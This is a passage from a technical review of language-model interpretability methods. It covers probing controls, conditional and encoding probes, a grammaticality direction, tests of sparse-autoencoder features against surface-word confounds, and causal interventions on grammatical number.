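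Low selectivity is hard to interpret too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that extracts labels by prompting the model, which scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe alone. The doubt is reasonable, because activations that identify a word already contain the information required to look up its random tag.

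Researchers still use control tasks, including to study models during training. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracks real and control probes for 12 tasks throughout the training of two Pythia models. One task is subject-verb agreement, with labels from a corpus of about 1.58 million sentences. Comparing the two kinds of probe matters because activations could become easier to classify in general as training goes on, which would show up as a rise in the control score.

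### Shuffled labels

Random tags for words don't suit a property like grammaticality, which belongs to whole sentences. Researchers instead shuffle the labels among the sentences and train the same kind of probe on the result. This baseline tests something different from Hewitt and Liang's, because a probe can learn the pattern in their random tags and apply it to new text. Shuffled labels contain no pattern, so even a very powerful probe should score at chance on new sentences. If it scores higher, something is wrong with the experiment, such as the same sentences appearing in both the training and test sets.

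*Refit the Probe* (2026) shows the normal result. On a task about whether a count is odd or even, probes with shuffled labels averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, and the real probes scored at least 99.97%. This rules out chance as an explanation of the real score, but the real probes could still be relying on a correlated cue. Probe-Ably, a software tool that Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021) describe in *Does My Representation Capture X?*, assigns random labels to individual examples by default, so users who want to know whether a probe is memorising words need to supply their own control task.

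Shuffling labels is more useful when done within groups that share the suspected cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when inserted into another run. Activations from early steps succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the step. One control therefore shuffles the success and failure labels among activations from the same step. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still use the step but nothing else, so if the real probe scores higher, it must be using other information. All 50 probes scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

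The same design would work well for grammatical number. A researcher could shuffle the labels "singular" and "plural" among nouns ending in "-s", and separately among all other nouns. The control probe could still use the ending to predict the shuffled labels, so the real probe would have to classify words like "boss" and "children" correctly to outperform it.

### Separating a property from the word that carries it

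Comparing two probes does not always reveal what the model has added. For example, a layer might encode a word's part of speech only when the word is ambiguous, as with "waltzes", which can be a noun or a verb. Most words are unambiguous, so a probe on this layer would do worse than a probe on the word vectors that enter the model. Subtracting the word-vector probe's score from the layer probe's score would give a negative number, even though the layer contains exactly the information that the word vectors lack.

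Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the probe both. If $B$ is the word vector and $h$ the activation, they train one probe on the two joined together and another on $B$ with zeros in place of $h$:

$$\text{Perf}([B; h]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0])$$

Comparing a probe that has only the word vector with one that also has the activation measures what the activation adds. The activation isn't penalized for lacking information the word vector already supplies. In "these sheep", for example, the vector for "sheep" doesn't indicate whether the noun is plural, so if adding the activation improves the probe's predictions of number, the activation must carry information from the context.

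Behind the method is a change to the information criterion that Harding uses. A model computes its activations from the sentence, so they can never contain more information about number than the sentence itself. By that measure the raw text always does at least as well. Hewitt and colleagues therefore restrict the measure to what a chosen family of probes $\mathcal{V}$, such as linear ones, can extract:

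$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Z \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid B, h)$$

Each term on the right is the uncertainty about the property $Z$ that remains when using the best probe in the family. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the original, but no linear probe could extract it. On this view, a model's processing is useful when it makes a property easier to extract.

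Conditional probing partly confirmed what the selectivity results had suggested about ELMo. Under the older comparison, the first layer had 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech beyond the word vectors, and the second had 0.16. With conditional probing the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so the first layer still had more, but the gap halved. In RoBERTa, the older comparison showed information about parts of speech fading in the upper layers. Conditional probing showed that the information carried by the word itself was fading, while the information that depended on context persisted into much higher layers.

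Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, turn the procedure round. Their *encoding probe* predicts the activation from the properties. It is a linear regression whose inputs describe the word and its grammatical role, and its error is the share of the variation in the activations that it fails to explain:

$$UV = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2$$

Shen and colleagues fit the regression with all the properties, then refit it without some of them. If grammatical category seemed decodable only because the activations identify the word, leaving out category should not raise the error as long as word identity stays in. If the error does rise, category accounts for something that word identity does not.

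In BERT and in two versions of a speech model, removing the lexical properties raised the error more than removing the syntactic ones. Both removals raised it, so the activations reflect more than the identity of the words, but it is unclear how much of the additional information is grammatical category. The syntactic set also included the word's position in the sentence and the sentence's length, and BERT adds a marker of position to its input, so removing the whole set doesn't show whether the error rose because of grammar or position. Removing only the category labels would be a sharper test.

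An encoding probe also puts different properties on a common scale. In the speech model, leaving out speaker identity worsened the reconstruction less than leaving out the phonetic properties, even though a conventional probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. Shen and colleagues caution that such rankings depend partly on how detailed each property's description is, and that the method still finds only statistical associations.

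Comparisons between models need another control, because everything may be easier to read from a better model's activations. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recover sentence structure from 32 models and found no overall relation between the probes' performance and the models' scores on BLiMP. Performance did correlate with scores on one phenomenon, the agreement of words like "themselves". But the performance of a control probe, which recovered only how similar words are in meaning, correlated strongly with scores on another, irregular word forms. One correlation among 13 phenomena is weak evidence that syntax explains the scores.

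### A single direction for grammaticality

Li and Kim avoid much of the problem of overpowered probes by using one that hardly learns. Their direction is the difference of averages mentioned earlier, with $\mu^1$ for grammatical and $\mu^0$ for ungrammatical sentences:

$$\theta = \mu^1 - \mu^0, \qquad g(x) = \sigma(\theta^{\top} x)$$

The probe classifies a sentence as grammatical if $\theta^{\top} x$ is above zero. It has no weights to tune, and Li and Kim always use the last layer. They usually take the activation at the final full stop or question mark. They first subtract the average activation for the same token, so that the probe cannot separate sentences by, for example, whether they end in a full stop or a question mark.

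They applied this to 25 models from the GPT-2, Llama, OLMo, Pythia and Qwen3 families, ranging from 14 million to 14 billion parameters. All of the models score above chance at identifying the grammatical sentence in BLiMP's pairs. For each test, they fitted the probe 100 times, usually on 1,600 sentences, and did the same with shuffled labels. They counted a probe as successful on a dataset if its accuracy was on average at least 5 percentage points above the shuffled-label results and the difference was significant after correcting for multiple tests.

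By this rule, probes fitted to examples from the linguistics literature succeeded on 13.4% to 94.0% of BLiMP's 67 datasets, depending on the model, and on at least 27 datasets for every model except the smallest. These rates measure how widely the signal occurs, not how strong it is. With two equally common classes, a probe can succeed at about 55% accuracy, and even in five of the strongest models the average accuracy for English was 66.6%. When the probe only had to rank the two sentences in a pair, it did between 13.4 points worse and 6.9 points better than the model's own probabilities, with better results for larger models.

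### Where the signal begins and how far it carries

A probe for grammaticality should detect no signal before the sentence becomes ungrammatical. Annotations for 40 of the BLiMP datasets mark the critical word, the first word after which no continuation can make the sentence grammatical. Li and Kim fitted probes at that word, at the word before it and at the end of the sentence. In all 25 models, the probes detected a signal at the critical word and at the end, but not at the word before.

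This check is weaker than it looks for some of the pairs. If two sentences are identical up to the critical word, their activations before that word are identical too, so no probe could distinguish them. The check is more informative where the sentences already differ, as in "The author near the senators is" and "\*The authors near the senators is". At "senators", the subjects differ in number but neither sentence contains an error yet, so the check could expose a probe that only detects plural subjects. Li and Kim also chose the 5-point margin after seeing that scores at the earlier word ranged from 2.62 points below the shuffled baseline to 1.65 above it. The lack of successes there therefore partly reflects the choice of margin, though the scores are clearly close to the baseline.

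To test generality, Li and Kim also fitted a probe to each of the 40 datasets and applied it to all 40, for a total of 1,600 combinations per model. With activations from the end of the sentence, the share of combinations that succeeded ranged from 7.81% in the smallest model to 94.38% in Llama-3.1-8B. Leaving out combinations from the same phenomenon lowered this share by only 2.2 points on average, so a probe fitted to one phenomenon, such as negative polarity items, often works on another, such as verb agreement. Accuracy was still higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena, by 6.6 points at the end of the sentence and 14.0 at the critical word. Similarity between datasets in length, vocabulary and activations explained some of the variation in accuracy, but the signal remained well above the baseline after Li and Kim adjusted for this similarity.

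They also fitted probes to English sentences in five of the strongest models and tested them on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin. In the two Llama models, success rates were only slightly lower than for probes fitted to the language being tested, but in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B they dropped sharply. Wang and colleagues' English probe also transferred, and generally beat probability in the six languages they tried, although probability was still better at choosing between the sentences in Dutch minimal pairs. A direction that works in Mandarin can hardly depend on English word endings or the quirks of BLiMP's templates, but the evidence for a direction shared between languages is good for only some of the models.

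### Whether the direction tracks probability or acceptability instead

Ungrammatical sentences tend to be improbable, so the probe might be measuring probability instead of grammaticality. To check this, Li and Kim trained probes on grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth of their material and ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth, then tested them on other datasets. A probe that relied on probability would learn to treat probable sentences as ungrammatical and should do badly. The largest drop in any model's average accuracy was 3.19 points, and some models improved.

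This is the most convincing experiment in the study, because the rival explanation made a definite prediction that failed. But a direction that registers abrupt local drops in probability, rather than violations themselves, might also pass the test. A sentence can have a low total probability because it is long or full of rare words, even if no single word is very surprising in context, whereas a violation often makes one word very surprising. Ruling out this narrower explanation would require grammatical sentences with one very surprising word.

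Acceptability was harder to separate from grammaticality. Li and Kim assembled 26 datasets that contrast sentences in other ways, such as plausible with implausible, true with false, or easy with hard to picture. Probes fitted to grammaticality succeeded on these datasets 11.2% of the time, and probes fitted to them succeeded on grammaticality 11.5% of the time, compared with 55.9% for transfer between grammatical datasets. Grammaticality therefore overlaps somewhat with these contrasts, mostly in a few of the datasets. In a related test, probes fitted to plausible sentences lost 1.06 points on average when tested only on implausible ones.

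To see whether the overlap could explain the results, they removed it. If $\phi$ is the direction for one of the other contrasts, they subtracted from $\theta$ the part that lies along $\phi$:

$$\theta_{\phi} = \theta - \frac{\theta \cdot \phi}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}\, \phi$$

In one version, $\phi$ was the average of the directions from all 26 datasets. Since averaging might weaken a strong signal from one dataset, another version used the single direction most similar to $\theta$. Both versions left the probes' performance nearly unchanged, except in some of the smaller models. As a control, Li and Kim made $\phi$ the average of 26 directions for grammaticality from other datasets. The probes could then no longer tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, so the procedure does remove a signal that the two directions share.

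The test suggests that the probe detects more than plausibility or truth. But the test removes only one direction at a time, and a model might encode plausibility in several. The 26 datasets also don't cover everything that makes sentences sound bad. For instance, none isolates processing difficulty, and people often reject grammatical sentences that are hard to follow.

### What Li and Kim did not test

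Li and Kim never change an activation, so their results cannot show whether a model uses the direction they found. A feature can be decodable without driving behaviour, as Tiwari, Davis and colleagues found for a probe of truthfulness in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026). Li and Kim's results are also compatible with Hardy and Padó's failure to find dedicated error detectors, since many separate processes could together produce a readable direction.

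Li and Kim measured the signal in the last layer at the final full stop, which makes the gap wider. An activation in the last layer can affect only the prediction of the next token, because no later layer can pass it on to other positions. By the time the model processes the full stop, it has already given every word in the sentence its probability. The direction at that point therefore cannot have made an ungrammatical sentence less probable. An earlier layer might compute the same distinction in time to affect the words after the error, but showing that requires an intervention there.

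## Testing what makes a candidate feature respond

A researcher who trains a probe starts with a property and uses training to find a direction for it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead produces thousands of unlabelled features, and the researcher has to find out which of them, if any, respond to the property. It is easy to find features that seem to respond to it, but harder to show that they respond to the property itself and not to something that usually occurs with it.

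### Finding candidates by contrast

Researchers usually search for features by comparing texts that have the property with texts that lack it. They run both sets through the language model and the autoencoder, then rank the SAE features by how much their activations differ between the sets. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with singular and plural nouns placed after "The". It scores each feature with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random activation from one set exceeds a random activation from the other, minus the chance of the reverse. The score runs from −1 to 1, and the paper treats features above 0.7 or below −0.7 as worth investigating. Hardy and Padó also search by comparison, using a sensitivity score to find features associated with ungrammatical sentences.

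A high score shows that a feature separates the two sets, but not why. The sets may differ in many ways, and a feature that responds to any one of those differences can score highly. For example, texts in which a model reasons step by step are full of words like "wait" and "therefore", so a feature that responds only to "wait" will separate them from ordinary prose very well.

In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward answers from reinforcement learning and labeled them good and bad reasoning. They then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for these answers. When they kept only the features that distinguished the two groups, the groups formed clean clusters, with a score of 0.79 on a scale where 0 means no separation and 1 is the maximum. With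 all the features included, the score was 0.005. Much of the 0.79 comes from the selection, because they chose features that separated these answers and then measured the separation on the same answers.

Nagilla and colleagues also trained a classifier using only the words and short phrases in the answers, with no data from inside the model. On new answers it scored 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier using only the answer's length, whether the reasoning section was closed and whether there was a boxed final answer scored 0.70. They conclude that the features mostly track whether a solution is complete. The evidence for completeness is somewhat weak, because the 0.70 has a margin of 0.20 either way and the word-based classifier did about as well after they removed the answer formatting. Still, if surface wording alone can separate the groups, a feature that separates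 them need not represent good reasoning.

### Why sparsity can favour a cue

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect this and the fullest experimental test of it so far.

Their theorem concerns an idealised autoencoder. Suppose every activation from a reasoning text has two parts. One is a cue of strength $a$, which always lies along the same direction. The other is content of overall size $b$, which varies randomly across $k-1$ further directions because people can phrase and arrange the same reasoning in many ways. The autoencoder minimises its reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of its weights' sizes. The best solution shrinks every weight by $\lambda/2$ and sets any weight smaller than that to zero.

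The cue sits in one direction, so it loses only $\lambda/2$. The content is spread thinly, with roughly $b/\sqrt{k-1}$ in each direction, and most of it falls below the cutoff once there are enough directions. The expected squared size of the content that survives is at most

$$b^2\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 1, $\lambda$ is 0.2 and the content varies over 400 directions, the cue keeps a weight of 0.9 and at most about 5% of the content's squared size remains.

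The theorem assumes that the cue is the only stable thing about reasoning. If all reasoning also shared a direction, the same mathematics would preserve that direction too. So the theorem explains how an autoencoder could miss reasoning but doesn't show that it does, and Ma and colleagues present it only as motivation for their experiments. An autoencoder seems less likely to miss grammatical number in this way, since number has just two values in English and one direction could carry it. It seems more likely to miss a general detector of ungrammatical sentences, because a wrong verb ending and an island violation look nothing alike. But Li and Kim found that one direction transfers between such errors, which suggests that they have something in common.

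### What would count as a reasoning feature

Ma and colleagues say that an SAE feature is a *genuine reasoning feature* only if it meets three criteria:

- *Reasoning specificity*: it activates reliably on text that involves reasoning, and much less on other text.
- *Non-spurious correlation*: it does not activate on other text just because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
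- *Semantic invariance*: it stays about as active when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words or a different style without changing the logic.

Contrastive selection addresses only the first criterion. For their reasoning texts, Ma and colleagues used a set of difficult mathematics problems with worked solutions and a set of general questions with written-out reasoning. The comparison texts came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. They cut everything into pieces of 64 tokens, recorded each feature's highest activation in each piece, and ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation:

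$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{\,\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{other}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

They kept the top 100 features for each of 14 combinations of model, layer and reasoning set. The average $d$ of these features ranged from 0.675 to 1.043, which is medium to large by the usual conventions, so the features seemed to meet the first criterion fairly well.

For a given layer of the two Gemma-3 models, only 11 to 32 of the 100 features found with the mathematics problems were also on the list from the general questions. If the candidates tracked reasoning as such, the lists should have overlapped much more. The contrast is also much looser than a minimal pair, because a worked mathematics solution differs from a random web page in topic, format and vocabulary as well as in whether it contains reasoning.

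### Inserting trigger words

To test the second criterion, Ma and colleagues found the words and short phrases that most strongly activated each candidate and inserted a few of them into non-reasoning text, typically three tokens in a 64-token piece. They tried eight methods, including putting the words at the front, scattering them, replacing existing words and inserting two- or three-word phrases. They compared 500 altered pieces with 500 unaltered ones, again using Cohen's $d$, and classified each feature by the method that raised its activation the most.

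The table gives the classes, with the number of features in each for two models at layer 22, using candidates from the mathematics problems:

| Class | Effect of insertion | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | $d$ of 0.8 or more | 23 | 63 |
| Partially token-driven | $d$ from 0.5 to 0.8 | 6 | 9 |
| Weakly token-driven | $d$ from 0.2 to 0.5 | 16 | 18 |
| Context-dependent | $d$ below 0.2, or not significant | 55 | 10 |

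Across the 14 combinations, between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded to inserted words. The share fell as low as 43% in three further models, and the effects were mostly weak in the two Gemma-2 models. Ma and colleagues also tried choosing the candidates by other measures of contrast in one setting, but this didn't help, since 95% or 96% responded.

Taking the best of eight methods makes the test more likely to find a response, but with 500 pieces on each side, chance alone would rarely produce a $d$ of 0.2. The response is harder to interpret. In Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, insertion raised the candidates' mean activation from 416.5 to 549.8, close to their mean of 558.3 on reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26.2 to 68.5, compared with 144.2 on reasoning text, so a few very active features account for much of the apparent match in means.

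A response to inserted words also doesn't show that a feature responds only to those words. A feature that responds to real changes of plan might well become somewhat active at "wait", since the word is a good sign that a change of plan is coming. A researcher needs to test the feature on reasoning with the words removed to tell whether it responds to the words alone or also to the change of plan. Ma and colleagues ran that test only on the features that had not responded to inserted words.

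### Searching for counterexamples

For these context-dependent features, up to 20 per combination, they had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, look for counterexamples. It received the tokens that most activated the feature, some reasoning texts that activated it strongly, and the activation at each token. From these it proposed a hypothesis about what the feature detected. It then wrote two kinds of text:

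- *False positives*: text without reasoning that should activate the feature if the hypothesis is right.
- *False negatives*: paraphrases of the feature's most activating reasoning texts, with the same meaning but different wording, that should leave it inactive.

Ma and colleagues ran every text through the model under study. A false positive counted only if it activated the feature to more than half of its maximum on the reasoning texts, and a false negative only if the activation stayed below a tenth of that threshold. For a feature with a maximum of 100, a false positive had to activate it above 50 and a false negative had to keep it below 5. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, stopping early once it had three successes of each kind. It then gave a verdict on the feature.

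It judged none of the 248 features to be genuine, and was highly confident that 236 of them responded to something else. It also judged none of the 117 features from the three additional models to be genuine. In a breakdown covering 153 features, finding counterexamples took no more than two rounds for three quarters of them.

One feature in Gemma-3-4B, for example, responded to the word "to" in phrases such as "I need to". It was strongly active on a cake recipe and on the thoughts of someone hiding from guards, but barely active when an explanation of how to calculate a rectangle's perimeter avoided such phrases. Other features responded to the pronoun "I" in statements of intent, or to words like "effectively" and "thoroughly" near "first" and "next".

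Some of the counterexamples are disputable. One supposedly non-reasoning text is about checking a car's tyres and includes the sentence "I need to figure out which tire looks low", which sounds like reasoning. Some of the paraphrases turn a plan into a plain statement, so they may have removed some of the reasoning along with the wording. The same language model wrote the texts and judged them. Ma and colleagues used the procedure only on candidate reasoning features, so nobody knows how often a correctly labelled feature would pass. Because the procedure allows up to 50 attempts of each kind and requires only three successes, even a good feature might fail.

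These doubts make "none of 248" less informative than it sounds, but they don't show that the candidates represent reasoning. A feature that falls to under 5% of its maximum when someone rewords a subtraction problem is a poor match for reasoning.

### What the failures leave open

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to individual SAE features selected by contrastive methods. A feature might respond both to a cue and to some aspect of reasoning. The model might also represent reasoning across many features, or in a form that no single direction captures, and their tests would not detect either.

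They also ran one small experiment on behaviour, amplifying three of the candidate features in Gemma-3-12B while it answered difficult questions. They describe the results as minimal changes or declines. In one case, accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%. Strong amplification can damage a model's output in many ways, so the drop is weak evidence of what the feature represents.

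The type of autoencoder may also be partly at fault. An ordinary SAE reconstructs the activation at one token at a time, so its training favors features that record which word is there. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) averaged Qwen3.5-9B's activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens and trained SAEs on the averages. They then looked for features that detect backtracking, meaning the revision of a plan. Such a feature should respond to "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", even though it lacks the word "wait", and should not respond to "Please wait by the entrance".

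In passages rewritten to keep the backtracking but remove its usual cue words, the best feature from one of these SAEs detected 66% of the cases, while features from two token-by-token SAEs detected under 5%. Wang, Yang and colleagues had fixed the features and their cutoffs before testing them on these passages, so the result avoids the selection effect in the reward experiment. The feature might still rely on other vocabulary that tends to go with changed plans. But the result makes the failure of token-level features much weaker evidence that the model has no usable information about backtracking.

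### Refuting a description with near misses

Most SAE features get their labels from a language model that reads a feature's most activating texts and describes what they have in common. To check the label, a second model reads only the description and predicts which new texts will activate the feature. This test is too easy if the texts that don't activate the feature are chosen at random. A feature that responds only to comments in Python code could pass with the label "programming", because hardly any random text is about programming.

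Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, address this with *close negatives*, sentences selected by similarity to be more likely to expose a wrong description. For the Python feature, a close negative would be program code without comments. Ma et al. report that automatic descriptions tend to be too broad, and that testing with close negatives reveals biases in existing interpretation methods. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead uses texts on which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active as hard cases.

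A researcher can also test a description by having a language model write sentences that fit it and measuring whether they activate the feature, as *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does. One feature in Gemma-2-9B had a label about coding syntax and web development, but a sentence about an HTML template, which fitted the label, did not activate the feature at all. A better description was specific to the programming language Dart, and a sentence that fitted it activated the feature strongly. This method is better at catching descriptions that are too broad than ones that are too narrow, because every sentence it tests fits the description. For example, sentences about Dart would not show whether the feature also responds to other programming languages.

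*SAGE* (2025) automates more of the process by having a language model propose several hypotheses about a feature and test each one with short sentences, including negative controls that should leave the feature inactive. The model is instructed to run at least two or three tests per hypothesis. That minimum is enough to rule out a bad hypothesis, but passing so few tests is only weak evidence that a hypothesis is correct.

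Features with narrow descriptions can pass these tests. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature for one kind of copying. It becomes active when a word that was followed by "board" earlier in the text appears again. One rival explanation was that the feature responds whenever the model is about to predict "board". To test this, the researchers wrote a sentence about a student running her fingernails down "a chalk", where the model confidently predicts "board" even though it hasn't appeared earlier in the text. The feature stayed inactive, but it became active when they changed such sentences to include the repetition. Another rival explanation was that the feature responds to repetition in general, but on random repeated text it was active only where "board" was the repeated word.

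The feature also missed some cases that fit the description, where the pattern was present but "board" was clearly not the right next word. This suggests that the feature responds only when the repetition makes "board" a sensible continuation. This revised description is plausible but needs to be tested on new sentences.

### Plural subjects or words ending in "s"

The same approach works for a feature that supposedly responds to plural subjects. Suppose a researcher found it by comparing texts like "The senator" with texts like "The senators". As with probes, a detector of final "s" would have scored just as well. So would a feature that responds to any plural noun, whether or not it is the subject.

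The researcher therefore needs texts on which the three explanations disagree. The table shows what each of them predicts at the last word of the text:

| Text | Plural subject | Word ending in "s" | Any plural noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators | active | active | active |
| The children | active | inactive | active |
| The boss | inactive | active | inactive |
| The author near the senators | inactive | active | active |
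| The senators near the author | active | inactive | inactive |
| The author and the child | active | inactive | inactive |

The first text can't serve this purpose, whichever nouns the researcher tries in it. "The boss" and "The children" are the most useful texts for exposing a feature that detects a final "s". "The boss" is a potential false positive, and "The children" serves the same function as Ma and colleagues' paraphrases because it keeps the plural but removes the final "s". If the feature is active at "boss" and inactive at "children", the claim about plural subjects is wrong. If it is active at "children" and inactive at "boss" but also active at the end of "The author near the senators", it probably responds to plural nouns in general.

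The texts stop before the verb because "is" and "was" also end in "s". Where the researcher measures activation matters too. Ma and colleagues record the highest activation anywhere in a text, and by that measure all three explanations predict activity for "The senators near the author", because it contains "senators". Only the activation at "author" distinguishes them. Inactivity there would still not necessarily refute the claim, because the feature might mark number at the noun itself, and later layers might fetch it from there when the model needs a verb. The researcher therefore has to state in advance where the feature should be active. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* gives a good example in its sample hypothesis that a particular feature is present at the final token because the main subject is plural, and that the feature promotes plural verbs.

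The researcher should test several irregular plurals, such as "men", "mice" and "geese", because the feature might respond to a list of common plurals that happens to include "children". The researcher should also test singulars that end in "s", such as "bus", "glass" and "lens". "Sheep" is especially useful because its singular and plural forms are the same. A feature that recognises individual words should be equally active at "sheep" in "that sheep" and "those sheep", whereas a feature for plural subjects should be active only in the second. "That sheep" is a better singular example than "this sheep" because "this" ends in "s".

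The researcher could adopt Ma and colleagues' thresholds and state beforehand that the claim fails if singulars like "boss" activate the feature above half its maximum, or if irregular plurals activate it below 5%. Many results will fall between these thresholds. For example, "children" might activate the feature at 30% of its maximum and "senators" at 90%. Such a feature may respond to both the "s" ending and the grammatical number, so calling it a plural-subject feature would be about as misleading as calling it a detector of the letter "s".

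## Testing whether the model uses the feature

A feature can be active at every plural subject, and nowhere else, without influencing the verb form the model predicts. To test whether the model uses the feature, a researcher has to change its value, run the later layers on the altered activation, and measure whether the probabilities of "is" and "are" change.

*Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) offers working definitions of three things such experiments can show. Features are sufficient if activating them produces the behaviour, necessary if suppressing them damages it, and specific if matched random changes don't have the same effect. These terms are weaker here than in logic, since a feature could be necessary for agreement on the test sentences but not on others.

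### Three ways to change an activation

Suppose the text so far is "The author near the senators" and the model gives "is" a higher probability than "are". A researcher suspects that a direction $a$ of length one encodes whether the subject is singular or plural. At "senators", the last token before the verb, the activation $h$ has the value −2 along this direction. If the subject is "authors" instead, the value is 3.

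*Ablation* sets the value to zero:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot a)\,a$$

For a feature from a sparse autoencoder, the researcher subtracts the feature's contribution, which is its weight times its direction. If the model depends on the feature, "is" should lose most of its advantage over "are", and the distractor "senators" might even make "are" more likely. But zero may not be a neutral value. If singular subjects had values around 1 and plural ones around 6, setting the value to zero would make the subject look more singular. Using the average over many sentences instead of zero avoids this particular problem.

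*Counterfactual intervention* sets the value to one typical of plural subjects, such as 3. The prediction is now more definite, because the probability of "are" should rise relative to that of "is" and probably exceed it. A common version adds a multiple of the direction, $h' = h + \alpha a$, but choosing $\alpha$ is difficult. If it is too small, the subject stays singular, and if it is too large, the activation moves further along the direction than it would for any real plural subject. Number has only two values in English, but the method also works for properties that come in degrees. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) reports that editing verb bias, a measure of which sentence structures tend to follow a given verb, shifted the model's preferences between structures accordingly.

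*Interchange intervention* takes the new value from a second sentence, so nobody has to choose it. This is the swap that Arora and colleagues use, here with "The author near the senators" as the base sentence $b$ and "The authors near the senators" as the source sentence $s$:

$$f^*(b,s) = f(b) + \big(f(s)\cdot a - f(b)\cdot a\big)\,a$$

Suppose the vectors have only two entries, with $f(b) = (-2, 7)$, $f(s) = (3, 1)$ and $a = (1, 0)$. The difference along $a$ is 5, so the result is $(3, 7)$. The first entry now comes from the sentence about several authors, while the second still comes from the sentence about a single author. If the first entry encodes grammatical number and the model uses it, the model should continue with "are".

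The result depends on where the researcher makes the swap. Information about the subject has to be present at some token in every layer to reach the output, but it doesn't stay at the same token. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) found that swaps worked at the early words in the early layers, at the middle words in the middle layers, and at the final word in the later layers. Swapping the value at "author" in a late layer may therefore do nothing, and a negative result at one position is evidence only against the claim that the model uses the feature there.

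### Measuring the effect

Arora and colleagues measure the strength of an intervention by its log odds-ratio. With $P$ for the probabilities before the swap and $P^*$ for those after it, the score for this pair is

$$\log\left(\frac{P(\text{is})}{P(\text{are})}\cdot\frac{P^*(\text{are})}{P^*(\text{is})}\right)$$

Suppose the model first gives "is" a probability of 0.30 and "are" 0.03, and afterwards gives "is" 0.05 and "are" 0.20. The first ratio, "is" to "are", is 10, and the second, "are" to "is", is 4. The score is the natural logarithm of their product, 40, which is about 3.7. A score of zero means the ratio between the two verbs' probabilities did not change.

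The score doesn't show which verb is more probable after the swap. If "is" had started a thousand times as probable as "are" and finished 25 times as probable, the score would again be 3.7, even though "is" would still be more probable. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses a stricter measure, interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of cases in which the altered model's output matches the prediction. The log odds-ratio also leaves out every other word. In the example, the score would be the same if the two verbs' probabilities had fallen to 0.0005 and 0.002 after the swap and the rest of the probability had gone to nonsensical words. Researchers need to check separately that the output still makes sense.

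### What a probe reads and what changes the output

Probes take much less compute than interventions, so it would be useful if a probe's weights showed which features the model uses. Tiwari and colleagues tested this in September 2026. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to respond to factual statements with "True" or "False", and to give the wrong answer. They used a probe whose direction separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly, and a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features at the same layer. They then ranked the features in two ways. The first ranking takes the dot product of the probe's direction $w$ and the feature's direction $d_i$, which is high for features the probe is sensitive to. The second uses gradients, which measure how much the gap between "True" and "False" would change if the feature's activation changed very slightly.

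Only 12 of the top 100 features in each ranking appeared in both, though fewer than one match would be expected by chance. The overlap stayed between 11% and 14% whether the comparison covered the top 16 features or the top 200.

They then ablated the features and counted how often the model's answer changed. Removing features from both lists changed 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing equally many features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and random ones changed 1%. The model went on answering "True" or "False" every time, so it had not simply broken down. In a comparison of sets of 16 features, they also recorded how far each ablation moved the probe's own reading:

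| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by probe direction and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| On both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest by gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

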